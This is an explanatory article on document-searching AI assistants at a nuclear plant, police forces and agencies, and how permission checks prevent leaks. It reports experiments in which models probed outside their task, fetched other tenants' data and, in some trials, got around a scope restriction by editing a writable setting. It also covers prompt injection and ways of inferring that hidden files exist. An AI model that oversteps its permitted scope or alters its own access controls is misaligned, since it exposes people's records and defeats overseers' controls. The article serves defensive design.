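# AI assistants that search sensitive institutional archives: permissions, leaks and refusals

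## What these assistants do and what their archives contain

A document-grounded assistant is an AI system that searches documents and writes its answer from what it finds. Utilities, police forces and government agencies now offer such assistants to their staff, who can ask questions in ordinary words instead of searching several databases. The assistant's archive is all the internal records it can search, which may include files, emails, case records and engineering documents.

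Few people inside an institution are allowed to read its whole archive. A maintenance engineer has no reason to see personnel files, and a detective on one case may have no right to see the informant records of another. Before assistants arrived, bad filing gave some accidental protection, because a document that too many people had permission to open was fairly safe if nobody knew where it was. Good search removes that protection. An assistant may show people records they should not see, or combine individually harmless records into something sensitive, a problem known as aggregation. In technical archives it may also assemble dual-use content, meaning information with legitimate uses that could also help someone cause serious harm. An institution can keep documents away from the model or rely on the model to withhold them, and the two methods fail in different ways.

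### From a question to an answer

An engineer in the control room of a nuclear plant who sees that a valve is slow to close might ask the assistant whether that valve has stuck before and what fixed it. At the Diablo Canyon plant in California, an issue with a single valve set off a six-month investigation that pulled staff away from their regular duties, according to Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Frontier supercomputer ushers in new era of nuclear AI*. Erin Bowe, who supervises innovation at the plant, wanted a tool that would take a request such as "find valve X" and return the part's entire history.

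Most of the processing happens before the engineer types anything. Software first turns every document into text, using optical character recognition for old scans. (Many of Diablo Canyon's records started out on microfiche and similar obsolete formats, Utility Dive reported in 2024.) The software then cuts the text into chunks of perhaps a few hundred words, and an embedding model converts each chunk into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. Passages about the same thing get similar embeddings even when they share few words, so "valve failed to seat" and "valve would not close fully" should have similar ones. The chunks and their embeddings make up the index, the searchable copy of the archive.

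Because the index is a copy, an employee who cannot open the original file may still read its text through the index, unless whoever built the index also copied the file's access restrictions.

When the engineer submits the question, the same embedding model converts it into a list of numbers, *q*. The software compares *q* with the embedding *c* of each chunk, commonly by cosine similarity:

sim(*q*, *c*) = (*q* · *c*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*c*‖)

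This score is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, pictured as arrows. It equals 1 when the arrows point the same way and falls towards 0 as the meanings diverge. The software keeps the *k* chunks with the highest scores, where the designers choose *k* (ten, for example). It puts those chunks and the question in the context, which is the text a large language model receives for one answer, and the model writes its reply from that text. Engineers call the whole technique retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG.

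The formula has no term for permission. It scores closeness of meaning, so a confidential security plan that discusses the valve at length can outrank a routine work order that mentions it once. The procedure also returns *k* chunks even if none is useful, unless the designers add a minimum score. Richard Klafter is head of engineering at Atomic Canyon, the startup that built Diablo Canyon's system. He told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that feeding a language model the wrong content causes it to hallucinate, or produce false statements. Atomic Canyon therefore built its retrieval model first.

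Designers also have to choose how long each chunk should be. Klafter's team reports that doubling the length of text its embedding model could take in cut the amount of data to index by about half and let the system run twice as fast. Longer chunks also keep more of the surrounding explanation together. If "Confidential" is printed only on page 1, a chunk from page 40 won't contain it, so the software has to attach that marking to every chunk when it splits the document.

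So far the assistant has searched once, using the engineer's own words. An agent is a model that runs repeated searches and chooses its own queries. Given the same question about the valve, an agent might find a work order that cites a part number, search for that number, find a supplier's defect notice, and then look for every other valve in the plant that contains the part. It might then search the emails of the technician who signed off the last repair. The engineer typed none of those later queries and may never see them. With *k* set at ten, a single search puts ten chunks into the context, while an agent that searches eight times can bring in up to eighty, some from stores that the engineer would not have thought to open. Each extra search requires another decision about whether the engineer may have the text it returns.

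### Whose permission counts

For ordinary files, institutions already have ways of making that decision. The basic one is the access-control list (ACL), which records the people or groups that may read a document. When someone tries to open a file, the storage system checks the list. Lists of individual names become unmanageable in a large organisation, so administrators usually grant access to roles, such as "shift supervisor", and then assign people to those roles. When someone changes jobs, administrators can update their access by changing their role instead of editing thousands of lists.

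Roles are coarse, so some institutions write rules about attributes instead. An attribute is any recorded fact about the person, the document or the request. For example, a rule might allow access only if the employee belongs to the engineering department, the document concerns the employee's own plant and the request comes from a computer on the site. A particularly common document attribute is the sensitivity label, a marking such as "Confidential" that software can read and act on. The label records how sensitive a document is, but a rule must still specify who can access documents with that label.

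Need-to-know is stricter than any of these, because it requires a person to have a work-related reason to read a record as well as a suitable rank or role. A detective sergeant on a fraud team may have the rank and vetting for a domestic abuse file but no proper reason to open it. The rule is hard to enforce in software because reasons change faster than permission records do. The sergeant might join the abuse inquiry on Monday and leave it on Friday. Some record systems approximate the rule by tying access to case assignments, or by making the user enter a reason that a supervisor can check afterwards.

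The assistant has its own permissions, which are often much broader than the user's. The indexing software must open every document in the archive to build the index, so administrators tend to run it under an account that can read everything. Designers can have the system search with either the user's permissions or the assistant's. The first option limits users to documents they could already open. If the system uses the assistant's permissions, anyone who can ask a question can reach the whole archive unless another check prevents it.

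Computer scientists call this failure the confused deputy problem, in which a program uses its own authority for someone who lacks it. *The Confused Deputy* (Norm Hardy, 1988) introduced the term with a story about a compiler, a program that translates code, on a commercial time-sharing computer. The compiler had permission to write in a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. The same directory held the company's billing file. A user who had no right to change that file told the compiler to write debugging output to it, and the compiler overwrote the billing data.

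Nobody in Hardy's story broke into anything. The operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, when it should have checked the permission of the user who ran the compiler. A document-grounded assistant makes the same error with reading when it answers a clerk's question from the chief executive's mailbox. The clerk may not intend any harm, or even know where the answer came from.

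### A nuclear plant's records

Diablo Canyon shows how quickly an assistant's archive can change from public documents to sensitive ones. Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E) runs the plant, which is California's only operating nuclear power station. In November 2024, PG&E announced that it would install Neutron Enterprise, Atomic Canyon's document assistant, there. The companies called this the first on-site use of generative AI at a US nuclear plant.

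Estimates of what the plant holds vary widely. Maureen Zawalick, a PG&E vice president, spoke of about 9,000 procedures and 9 million documents in Reuters' *California's only nuclear plant to use AI*. Oak Ridge National Laboratory puts the databases at about 2 billion pages. If both estimates are right, the average document is more than 200 pages long. Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, mentioned only "millions of pages" to Utility Dive. Zawalick estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching the archive, roughly the working time of seven or eight full-time employees.

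PG&E introduced the assistant in stages. In April 2025, The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* reported that the first users were searching only public regulatory data from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), whose document system holds some 53 million pages. Atomic Canyon had trained its FERMI embedding models on the same pages because commercial models handled the industry's vocabulary poorly. PG&E planned to add internal documents in the third quarter of 2025, along with the text recognition and retrieval-augmented generation needed to search and summarise them.

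That stage appears to have gone roughly to plan. A PG&E representative said in KCBX's *PG&E reports on Diablo Canyon's future to an independent safety committee* (2026) that staff began using Neutron regularly in August 2025. Jordan Tyman, who directs the project at the plant, told Oak Ridge National Laboratory about a search tool built on both Diablo Canyon's and the NRC's documentation. Atomic Canyon told World Nuclear News, in *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet* (2026), that the product now connects to a station's "licensing basis, procedures, maintenance history, and engineering records".

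While Neutron searched only public documents, a poor search could waste an engineer's time or mislead them, but it could not disclose a secret. That became possible only when internal records were added. Lauderdale has called records retrieval a low-risk use of AI, and argued to The Markup that a worker who fails to find something can fall back on the old way of searching. This is a fair answer to the worry that a search will fail, but it doesn't address the risk that a search will show internal records to someone who shouldn't see them.

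PG&E's main published safeguard is the system's location. Neutron runs on eight NVIDIA H100 processors at the plant, and Zawalick and Lauderdale both said the installation has no cloud access, so sensitive internal documents do not leave the site. Zawalick added that the plant's data storage policies meet the nuclear information requirements of the NRC and the Department of Energy. Local hardware is a barrier to outsiders, but it does not determine which of the plant's own employees and contractors may read which records.

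Human review is the other safeguard PG&E emphasises. Richard McWhorter, a consultant to the plant's independent safety committee, watched a demonstration in December 2025 and told the committee that people still make the decisions and check that Neutron's information is correct. He saw no significant safety concern but advised the committee to review the plant's AI plans frequently, KCBX reported. Human review protects against wrong answers, but it comes too late to protect confidentiality because the employee checking an answer has already read it.

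The benefits are less well documented than the hardware. The American Nuclear Society's *PG&E launches AI solution at Diablo Canyon* described the aim as cutting searches from hours to seconds, and Zawalick acknowledged at the time that PG&E would have no hard data until the tool had been in use for a while. Zawalick later told Oak Ridge National Laboratory that productivity had risen in certain areas and that the return on the time invested was "very, very high", but gave no figure. PG&E has published a figure for a different document chatbot, which helps staff who plan new customer connections. PG&E's *AI helps service planning with project and customer connections* credits that tool with saving more than 1,400 hours of search time in its first month, worth over $200,000. This is the company's own count for a much simpler archive, so it is weak evidence about Diablo Canyon. It does show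 why managers want these systems, and why a control that blocks too many legitimate searches would meet resistance.

Other plants are following. In August 2026 Atomic Canyon and several industry bodies opened the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) to the bodies' US member plants. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) described it as a way for plant operators to access massive amounts of documents more efficiently. One NIVA assistant answers questions from regulatory guides, industry standards and technical reports, and another searches operating experience, the industry's records of past events at plants. Constellation Energy, which operates 21 reactors, was among the companies that tried NIVA during a six-month pilot. By October nearly all of the 94 US reactors had had the chance to bring AI into their operations, and most had done so, according to an *IEEE Spectrum*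 report quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026).

NIVA's documents belong to several organisations, a complication that a single plant does not have. Robert Austin of EPRI, the electric power industry's research institute, described the design for the NRC in *Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) Pilot Project* (2026). The partners keep control of their own data and infrastructure, and pilot users needed a login from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry safety body, plus special provision for the pilot. A login establishes that someone belongs to the industry, but not which of the partners' documents that person may read, and each partner may want to decide that differently.

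### Police and government offices

Sensitive police material is mostly about people. Kent Police and Essex Police, neighbouring forces in south-east England, began a joint project in November 2024 to extend their use of Microsoft 365, the office software suite, and to test whether its assistant, Copilot, could save time and improve written work. Essex bought 500 Copilot licences for £119,000 a year, or £238 each, according to the College of Policing's *Embedding Microsoft 365 (M365) to support cross-force collaboration* (2026). The project's user group included frontline officers, investigators, call handlers, analysts, corporate staff and senior leaders.

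Copilot differs from a purpose-built archive search in an important respect. It works inside the software that staff already use, and when it looks for material it draws on the emails, chats and files that the signed-in user can already open. It therefore runs on the user's authority, which is the right answer to the confused deputy. The protection is only as good as the existing permissions, though. If a spreadsheet of vulnerable witnesses sits in a folder that the whole force can open, Copilot may quote from it to anyone in the force. (Specialists call this oversharing: a document is readable by more people than its owner intended.)

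The two forces put much of their effort into training and oversight. Mandatory online training covers data protection, information security and the limits of AI output, and chief officers meet weekly with the leads for records management and data protection. The project's aims include auditability and mandatory human oversight of Copilot. The College of Policing entry, which the forces wrote themselves, does not list the stores that Copilot can search or describe any check on folder permissions before the rollout. An outsider cannot tell from it whether an investigator's Copilot can search only that investigator's correspondence or also years of shared case folders.

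The forces acknowledge that the project had no defined governance structure at the start, which slowed decisions, and that it committed to milestones before it had a project lead. Staff also asked for training that was more specific to their roles. Roles matter for access as well as training, because a call handler and a murder investigator need different records and can do different kinds of damage with them. The forces used surveys, interviews and case studies to evaluate time saved, quality and wellbeing, but their published summary does not include the number of hours saved.

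Government agencies often hold other organisations' secrets. The US Food and Drug Administration, which decides whether new medicines may go on sale, announced in June 2025 that its staff could use Elsa, an assistant for reading, writing and summarising. The agency said Elsa runs in a high-security government cloud, gives employees access to internal documents and keeps the information within the agency. It also said the underlying models do not train on data that regulated companies submit. A drug company would also want to know whether a reviewer handling a rival's application can ask Elsa about the company's manufacturing process. That depends on permissions inside the agency.

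### Two places to withhold a document

The engineer's question about the slow valve shows where an institution can step in. Suppose nine of the ten chunks closest to the question come from old work orders, and the tenth comes from the plant's security plan, which lists the valve among the equipment that guards must protect. The engineer is allowed to read the work orders but not the plan.

In retrieval-side permissioning, software outside the model decides which documents may enter the model's context for a given user, before the model reads them. If a search returns ten chunks, the software checks each one against an access control list or a sensitivity label. If one is restricted, it drops that chunk and passes on the other nine. The model cannot quote a passage it never received, however the user words the question. But the software needs a correct permission record for every document,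 and it normally checks documents one at a time, so it will pass on nine permitted chunks even if together they reveal what the tenth would have.

The alternative is model-side refusal, in which the model itself declines to open, use or reveal something. All ten chunks may enter the context, and the model, following its training or its instructions, leaves the security plan out of its answer. An agent can refuse earlier, by leaving a file closed after seeing its title in a list of results. A model can consider things that no ACL records, such as the apparent purpose of a question or what several passages reveal together. But once the plan is in the context, only the model's judgement keeps it from the engineer, and the model may judge differently if the engineer rephrases the question.

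## Checking permission before a document reaches the model

Call the archive *D*, and call the documents that a user *u* may read *A*(*u*). For the engineer with the slow valve, *A*(*u*) contains the work orders but not the security plan. A safe search returns only documents that are in *A*(*u*) and also close in meaning to the question. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the rule as

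{ *d* ∈ *D* : relevance(*q*, *d*) > *θ* and *P*(*u*, *d*) = permit }

Here *q* is the question, *θ* is a minimum relevance score and *P* is the institution's policy, which returns "permit" or "deny" for each user and document. Similarity scores measure only relevance, so a better embedding model will find the security plan more reliably even for users who are denied access to it.

Arceo and Narsing measured what happens when a system checks only relevance. They built an archive of 300 synthetic documents for three tenants, meaning customers or departments that share one system but must not see each other's data. When a user from one tenant asked for another tenant's documents, the search returned forbidden text in 98–100% of attempts. With a permission check in place, it returned none. In a separate test, they used artificial embeddings to make the tenants' documents almost alike, with a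 similarity of about 0.95, and 52% of queries leaked. Neither rate can be used to predict leaks in an ordinary office, because users in the first test asked for forbidden documents on purpose and the researchers set the similarity themselves in the second.

In *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, Sibo Liu (2026) found the same contrast in assistants that remember past conversations. Across 10,000 computer-generated histories, a memory search with no permission check put forbidden items into 82% of the 100,000 contexts it assembled. With two designs that checked permission first, none of the 200,000 contexts contained a forbidden item.

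### Screening the answer instead

If an institution lets the model read everything and only screens its answers, protected facts can still leak. In *Protection Is Not One Event*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a guard that deletes any run of eight tokens (words or pieces of words) matching a protected source. The guard cut verbatim copying of 20-token passages to zero. But an attacker who asked up to three questions, adapting each to the earlier replies, still recovered 48.3% of the hidden facts from Qwen3-8B, a small open model. The guard only matches wording, so it misses facts that have been rephrased. Some of the test documents came from Wikipedia, so some of the facts may have been in the model's training data already, but that is unlikely to explain the whole result.

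For this reason Arceo and Narsing treat the model as untrusted and assume that it may leak anything in its context. They place the permission check where the software assembles that context. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026), a blog post on the same design, argues that permission decisions should be deterministic and made entirely outside language models. There is a little evidence on the alternative of letting a model decide who may read what. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports a comparison over 389 queries in which an AI filter based on users' roles had an F1 score of 0.89, while an ordinary fixed filter scored 0.93 to 0.94. F1 accounts for both missed matches and mistaken ones, and a perfect score is 1.

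### Three places for the check

In late filtering, the software searches all of *D*, takes the *k* closest chunks, checks the user's permission for each one and passes the permitted ones to the model. OpenFGA's *RAG Authorization*, the documentation for a permission system, describes checking whether the user has the "can_view" right for every candidate. A developer can add this check to a search engine that holds no information about users.

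In early filtering, the software first works out *A*(*u*) and then searches only *D* ∩ *A*(*u*), the part of the archive that the user may read. It can get the full list of readable documents from the permission system, and OpenFGA returns this list in a single call. The list becomes unwieldy when a user may read 200,000 documents. The indexing software can instead label each chunk with the groups allowed to read it, so that the search considers only chunks labelled with one of the user's groups.

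Row-level security enforces the restriction in the database rather than in the application's code. The database stores each chunk as a row in a table, and an administrator attaches a rule to the table specifying which rows each user may read. The application passes the user's identity to the database and requests the ten closest chunks. The database then adds the rule to that query, as it does to every other query on the table. In PostgreSQL, a widely used database, the rule does not apply to superusers or, by default, to the account that owns the table, so it gives no protection if the application connects through one of those accounts.

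| | Late filtering | Early filtering in the application | Row-level security |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model receives | Permitted chunks, often fewer than *k* | Up to *k* permitted chunks | Up to *k* permitted chunks |
| What the application receives | All *k* chunks, including forbidden text | Permitted chunks | Permitted chunks |
| What application logs may hold | Titles, scores and text of forbidden chunks | Permitted chunks and the user's groups | Permitted chunks |
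| If a programmer forgets the filter | Forbidden text enters the context with no error | The search covers all of *D* with no error | The engine still applies its rule |

Under late filtering, the application holds forbidden text only briefly, but other software can copy it during that time. An error report may include the whole list of candidates. Many systems also have a reranker, a second model that rescores the candidates, and it may run before the filter. If it does, and an outside company hosts it, the plant's security plan leaves the site even though the engineer never sees it. Namboothiri's *Authorization-First Retrieval* (2026) therefore requires permission before a document can become a candidate.

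The survey by Liu and colleagues cites Namboothiri for the statement that fetching documents first and checking permissions afterwards "still exposes unauthorized context in 86.1% of base queries". According to the survey's table of results, Namboothiri counted a "structural leak" whenever the search retrieved unauthorised chunks. Those chunks were exposed to the retrieval software, and a filter could still have removed all of them before the model read them, so the figure does not show how often users saw forbidden material.

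The same table lists lower rates, 41.3% and 29.5%, for leaks into answers, which Namboothiri detected by matching keywords. A late filter that removes all forbidden chunks can't produce an answer leak, so these leaks presumably came from runs in which some forbidden text reached the model. All the rates fell to zero when the system checked permission first. The 86.1% figure is a good reason to worry about logs and rerankers, but it doesn't reliably show how often users would see forbidden text.

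### When a programmer forgets the filter

An assistant may reach the archive through dozens of tools, such as those for searching work orders, emails and personnel records. If each tool applies its own filter, programmers have to remember to add it to each one. Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, point out that *n* tools working on *m* protected tables create up to *n* × *m* places to leave the filter out, or 1,200 with 30 tools and 40 tables. A tool with a missing filter returns more than it should without crashing or showing an error, and a tester with broad access won't notice.

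One remedy is to send every query through a single module that always adds the filter. The module that Baig and colleagues built returns an error if a programmer passes it an ordinary database query. This approach requires no change to the database, but code that bypasses the module can still read every tenant's rows. It is safer to enforce the filter in the database engine and give the application's account no rights to the unfiltered tables, because a query that bypasses the filter then fails. However, the deployment that Baig and colleagues measured used the module. Changing a production database requires new views, new accounts and formal approval, so many teams will settle for the module.

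*Beyond Similarity Search* (Budigi and Sirigiri, 2026) reports a simulation of an application with filter bugs, in which 0.2% of 1,000 queries leaked another tenant's data. No queries leaked data when the search and the permission condition were in one PostgreSQL query. The 0.2% depends on which bugs the researchers chose to simulate, so it is weak evidence of how often real programmers make mistakes.

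Budigi and Sirigiri also do not quite test row-level security. Their example query has the permission conditions written into it, so a programmer must include them each time. If they are left out, PostgreSQL will return everyone's documents. Row-level security would prevent this by attaching the rule to the table. Combining search and filter in one query does remove a different weakness, the delay between an update reaching one database and reaching the other. That delay averaged 3.54 milliseconds in the simulation of separate systems.

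### What late filtering misses

Suppose an archive has 50,000 chunks, a user may read 1% of them, and the search returns ten. Suppose also that relevance has nothing to do with permission, so each chunk near the top of the ranking has a 1% chance of being readable. Late filtering then leaves, on average,

10 × 0.01 = 0.1 permitted chunks

and the chance that at least one survives is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.096, or about 9.6%.

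In about nine out of ten searches, the model receives nothing. It may then tell the user that the archive has no information on the subject, even though it held 500 chunks the user could read. Early filtering ranks those 500 chunks and returns the best ten.

The usual fix for poor results is over-fetching, which means retrieving more candidates than the model needs. To end up with ten permitted chunks on average, the software must fetch 1,000, and to be 95% sure of at least ten it must fetch about 1,570. A modern database can do that quickly, but the application then handles about 1,500 forbidden chunks to answer one question, which exposes far more of them to logs and rerankers.

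People often have permission to read the documents relevant to their questions. An engineer who asks about a valve can probably read most of what the plant has written about valves, so late filtering might leave eight or nine of the ten chunks. It fails people with narrow access and people who ask about a subject on which a more privileged team has written most of the documents. A contractor who asks about door locks may be left with no chunks because all ten came from the security department's files.

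Arceo and Narsing measured the loss as an archive grows, using Recall@5, the share of the relevant documents that appear among the first five results. They used a database that could filter only after searching, and had it fetch five times as many candidates as it needed. Recall was 1.000 with 100 chunks, 0.100 with 1,000, 0.010 with 10,000 and 0.002 with 50,000. Each tenfold increase in the archive cut recall to a tenth, as expected if the number of candidates stays fixed and permitted chunks have no advantage in the ranking, so the result is close to a worst case. Databases that filtered during the search kept recall at 1.000 at every size.

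Checking permission need not slow the assistant much. In Arceo and Narsing's system, verifying the user's identity, evaluating the policy and finding the right store added about 19 milliseconds to a search. The model then took three to seven seconds to write its answer.

Sibo Liu found that late filtering matched early filtering exactly in all 10,000 histories, with a Recall@5 of 0.972 for both. But the experiment had too few competing items to reveal the failure that Arceo and Narsing found. There were at most eight about other people, and the late filter examined the top 20 items, so forbidden ones never filled its window.

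It provides evidence that a permission check can improve answers. The search with no check had a recall of only 0.674 because forbidden items took places that permitted ones should have had. On one type of question, its recall fell from 0.974 to 0.616 as the number of competing items rose from zero to eight, while the designs that checked permission before ranking stayed at 0.974. For the engineer, removing the security plan from the ten closest chunks makes room for another work order.

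Some institutions may prefer to give each team a separate index, which needs no filter. Liu tested a similar arrangement that limited the assistant to searching the memory of the current session, and recall dropped to 0.740. People are often entitled to material that someone filed elsewhere. A detective who works on two inquiries would need both indexes, and a document that both teams use would need a copy in each.

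Early filtering can still miss chunks that the user is allowed to read, because a large vector database seldom compares the question with every chunk. It uses an approximate index, which follows links from one chunk to similar ones and stops after a set number of candidates. If 99% of the chunks along the way are forbidden, the search may stop before it has found many that the user can read. Liu notes that filters undermine the assumptions these indexes rely on for good recall. A programmer may therefore think a system filters early when the engine actually discards forbidden chunks at the end. Nothing leaks, but the user gets too few results, as with late filtering. Budigi and Sirigiri timed their PostgreSQL queries and counted leaks but didn't report recall, so their study doesn't show whether the single query avoided this problem.

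### How the software knows whose search it is

All three designs require the identity of the user, *u*. An ordinary search page takes it from the login. When an agent searches, the model writes the request, and in some designs it also fills in the tenant or case number. The software then checks whether the user is entitled to that case.

That check is adequate for someone with one case, but a supervisor with forty cases is entitled to all of them, so a confused model can fetch records from any of them while the supervisor is working on just one. An attacker can cause this confusion through prompt injection, placing text in a document or message that the model wrongly treats as an instruction. Baig and colleagues call such a model a "stochastic deputy", a version of Hardy's confused deputy whose behaviour varies between runs.

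Researchers ran 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 of them, the models had a plausible excuse to look outside the current task and a tool that accepted a tenant number. The models tried to look outside the task 26 times, and the software served all 26 requests because the user was formally entitled to the data. When the researchers took the tenant number from the user's credential instead of the tool, no request could name another tenant. Even so, in 12 of 56 trials the models got around the restriction by changing the permitted scope in a setting the researchers had left writable. The scope has to come from a signed credential that the model can't edit.

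The filter must also run on a server that the institution controls. Arceo and Narsing found no leakage when the user's own application applied the filter, but anyone able to modify that application could switch the filter off. Long conversations can also leak documents, because text the assistant retrieved earlier may still be in the context after the user has lost access to it. Checking only new searches would miss this, so Arceo and Narsing recommend checking permission again on every turn.

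### Signs that a hidden document exists

A document's metadata can reveal restricted information even if the user can't open the file. The title "Misconduct inquiry: Sergeant Hale", for example, reveals that there was an inquiry into Hale. An assistant might show that title in a list of results, or copy it into a citation when a permitted summary refers to the restricted report. The filter therefore has to cover titles, file names, authors and dates as well as the text.

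Late filtering can reveal the existence of hidden documents through the number of results. Suppose the software always fetches ten chunks, then displays only those the user is allowed to see. An employee searches for "closure of the Northfield depot" and sees two results, then tries several other depots and sees ten each time. The eight missing results suggest that there are confidential documents about Northfield. The employee can add a month or a manager's name to the question and see whether the number of missing results changes. Early filtering fills all ten places with permitted chunks, which removes this particular signal.

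Rankings can carry a fainter signal that survives early filtering. Many systems combine embeddings with keyword search, which gives more weight to rare words. A simple version of that weight is

weight(*t*) = ln(*N* / *n*ₜ)

where *N* is the number of chunks in the index and *n*ₜ is the number containing the word *t*. Take a project codename that appears in one permitted chunk out of 50,000. Its weight is ln(50,000), or about 10.8. If 400 hidden chunks also contain it, the weight falls to ln(50,000 / 401), or about 4.8. The user sees none of the 400, but a search for the codename together with another word may now rank the permitted chunks in a different order. Someone who can see the scores could work out that the codename is common in files they cannot read.

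Both designs that Liu tested kept forbidden items from taking up places in the results, but forbidden text still affected the shared word counts. Preventing that would require separate counts for each audience. For most institutions this leak is small, and exploiting it takes patience and some skill. It matters more when the existence of a file is itself secret, as with a covert investigation or an informant.

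In a membership inference attack, the attacker tries to infer whether a document belongs to the collection. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists two defences, Mirabel and Ensemble Privacy Defense, that suppress the signals such attacks rely on. It adds that such defences commonly reduce usefulness, speed or retrieval quality.

Hiding every trace of restricted documents can mislead honest users. If the assistant leaves out three incident reports about a valve without saying so, an engineer may believe the valve's history is complete and make a bad decision. If it announces that it has withheld three reports, it confirms that they exist. One compromise is a fixed notice under every answer stating that the search covered only documents the user is allowed to read. Because the notice never changes, it doesn't reveal whether a particular search left anything out, but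 the engineer also can't tell from it when to ask somebody.

### Databases, links and summaries

Police forces and agencies keep much of their information in database tables, where a single permission for a whole document is not precise enough. A custody record might contain a name that every officer may see, a medical note for custody staff and a home address for the investigating team. *Beyond Document Retrieval* (2026) divides the permission check into three scopes. Entity scope covers the person or thing the question is about. Data scope covers the databases and business areas the user may query, and field scope covers the individual attributes the software must mask.

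An officer might ask an assistant what car a J. Carter drives. If the software finds three people with that name, it may list them so the officer can choose, but this discloses an informant if one entry comes from the informant register. *Beyond Document Retrieval* therefore puts the permission check before the software displays candidate names, and again before it runs the query. The software then confirms that the officer may use the vehicle database and removes fields such as the owner's address. It can't do all this in advance by marking documents, because the relevant person and database depend on the question.

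Some questions are only partly allowed. If the officer asks about the car and the medical history together, the assistant can refuse the whole request, answer the part about the car and explain what it left out, or ask for a narrower question. The explanation needs as much care as a list of titles, because "I can't show you this person's informant file" reveals that the file exists.

Row-level security can also make totals wrong. A query that counts complaints about an officer includes only the complaints that the user is allowed to read, so a manager with partial access may get the answer 2 when the true number is 11. This keeps the other complaints secret, but the manager has no reason to doubt the false number. If an administrator instead lets the count cover all the rows, a user can ask for totals by street or by date until a total of one identifies somebody.

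Assistants also need to check permission when they follow links between records. Some store their archive as a graph, in which a work order might link to a supplier, and the supplier to a legal settlement. A search that starts at a permitted work order can follow these links to a settlement the user isn't allowed to see. A defence called Retrieval Pivot checks permission at every step. The survey by Liu and colleagues reports that Retrieval Pivot's measure of risk fell from 0.95 to zero on three collections.

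An assistant may also save text that it has written, such as a weekly summary drawn from several case files. Sibo Liu's rule for a summary that mixes its sources is to let in only the people who may read every one of them:

audience(summary) = audience(*s*₁) ∩ audience(*s*₂) ∩ … ∩ audience(*s*ₙ)

A summary of an engineering report and a personnel file would be open only to people with access to both. In a test with eight such summaries, this rule kept each one available to at least one person, whereas a blanket ban on mixed summaries made all eight unavailable. The rule becomes more restrictive as sources are added, and a summary of 50 files may have hardly any permitted readers. Where the material allows it, the software can write a separate summary for each audience. When an answer goes to a group, the software must also check every recipient's access.

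### The record behind the check

Every zero in these experiments depends on a correct permission record. Arceo and Narsing assume that the login system assigns each user to the right tenant and that each document is labelled with the right owner. Liu makes similar assumptions about identity and warns that if the software mistakes one person for another, the check will carry out the wrong decision. The researchers also used the same permission labels to run the filter and to mark the results, so a wrong label would have gone unnoticed because the filter and the marking would have agreed.

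Small errors in reading the record can have the same effect. While building their system, Baig and colleagues found that their code for reading tenant numbers accepted digits from any script. Two group names, one in ordinary digits and one in Arabic-Indic digits, would look different to an administrator. The software nevertheless gave both groups access to the same tenant, and the database would have enforced that access without detecting the error.

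The check enforces the permissions on record, even if they are not what the institution intended. If a clerk has mistakenly shared the plant's security plan with contractors, all three designs will deliver it to them.

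## Permission records that are wrong, missing or out of date

Oversharing usually begins when someone tries to save time. A personnel officer who needs to share a salary spreadsheet with six managers quickly may give access to the "All staff" group, because the six have no group of their own. The other 3,000 employees can then open the spreadsheet too, but they don't know it exists, so nobody complains.

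Other permissions are correct at first but become wrong over time. An engineer joins a project for three months, moves to another site and stays in the project's access group for six years because no one is responsible for removing people. A manager shares a file through a link that works for anyone in the organisation. Colleagues forward the link, and in some storage systems each person who opens it becomes a permitted reader.

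Broken inheritance is harder to spot. A file normally takes its permissions from its folder, so an administrator can protect 500 files by changing one list. If someone shares one of those files separately, the storage system may give it its own list and stop applying changes from the folder. When the administrator later restricts the folder to the security department, everyone who already had access to that file can still read it, although the other 499 are restricted.

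Permission errors can exist for years without causing trouble. Suppose an employee can open 200,000 files, 40 of which should be closed to that person. Someone opening 20 files a day at random would find one of the 40 about every 250 working days. An assistant with the same permissions might retrieve one in response to a single question about salaries.

### Staff who found too much

Companies began to notice this in 2024, when they gave staff Microsoft 365 Copilot. That August, the programmer Simon Willison (2024) linked to a report that large companies had paused Copilot because their file permissions were disorganized. He called the problem more banal than the usual fears about AI security, and noted that the report's source, Jack Berkowitz, worked for Securiti, which sells data governance products.

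In November, Business Insider reported that some customers who turned on Copilot found that employees could read human resources documents or an executive's inbox. Slashdot's *Microsoft Copilot Customers Discover It Can Let Them Read HR Documents* (2024) quotes the explanation that the files had already been open, but the average employee had no tool for finding them. "All of a sudden Joe Blow can see the CEO's emails," said an anonymous Microsoft employee who knew of the complaints. The inbox claim is harder to explain than the HR files, since a mailbox normally starts out private to its owner.

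Two years later, the complaint was familiar enough to joke about. *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026), published in *Fortune*, describes a sketch in which an employee asks Copilot for help with her quarterly goals. Copilot draws on a restructuring file marked "Don't Share" and suggests she plan for her job ending in February. Michael Bargury, co-founder of Zenity, a security startup that sells software for monitoring AI agents, told John of "many cases" in which such agents had revealed material information to employees who should not have had it.

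Security leaders have responded by delaying or cancelling Copilot. *Microsoft Copilot Deployments Delayed Over Security Concerns* (Palmer, 2026) reported a July survey in which two-thirds of organisations had done so, and 73% of respondents in those organisations gave the exposure of confidential internal information as the reason. That is about half of the whole sample, a smaller share than the article's opening line suggests. CoreView, which ran the survey, sells software for managing Microsoft 365 and benefits from these concerns.

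Most of the people who describe the size of this problem sell a remedy for it, and none of them gives a count of incidents. Microsoft's position is better evidence, because the company sells Copilot and has an interest in playing the problem down. According to John, Microsoft calls oversharing one of the most common risks customers face when they introduce Copilot.

### Microsoft's reply

Microsoft also says that Copilot gives nobody new access. It says each prompt runs "in the security context of the user who initiates the prompt", so Copilot can use only items that the user already has permission to see.

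This is probably an accurate account of how the software works. Copilot could have obeyed every access-control list and still prompted the 2024 complaints. But customers were complaining about the effect, which was that obscure files had become easy to find. Bargury told John that the designers of enterprise permission systems assumed enough friction would deter a curious person, and agents don't get tired or frustrated.

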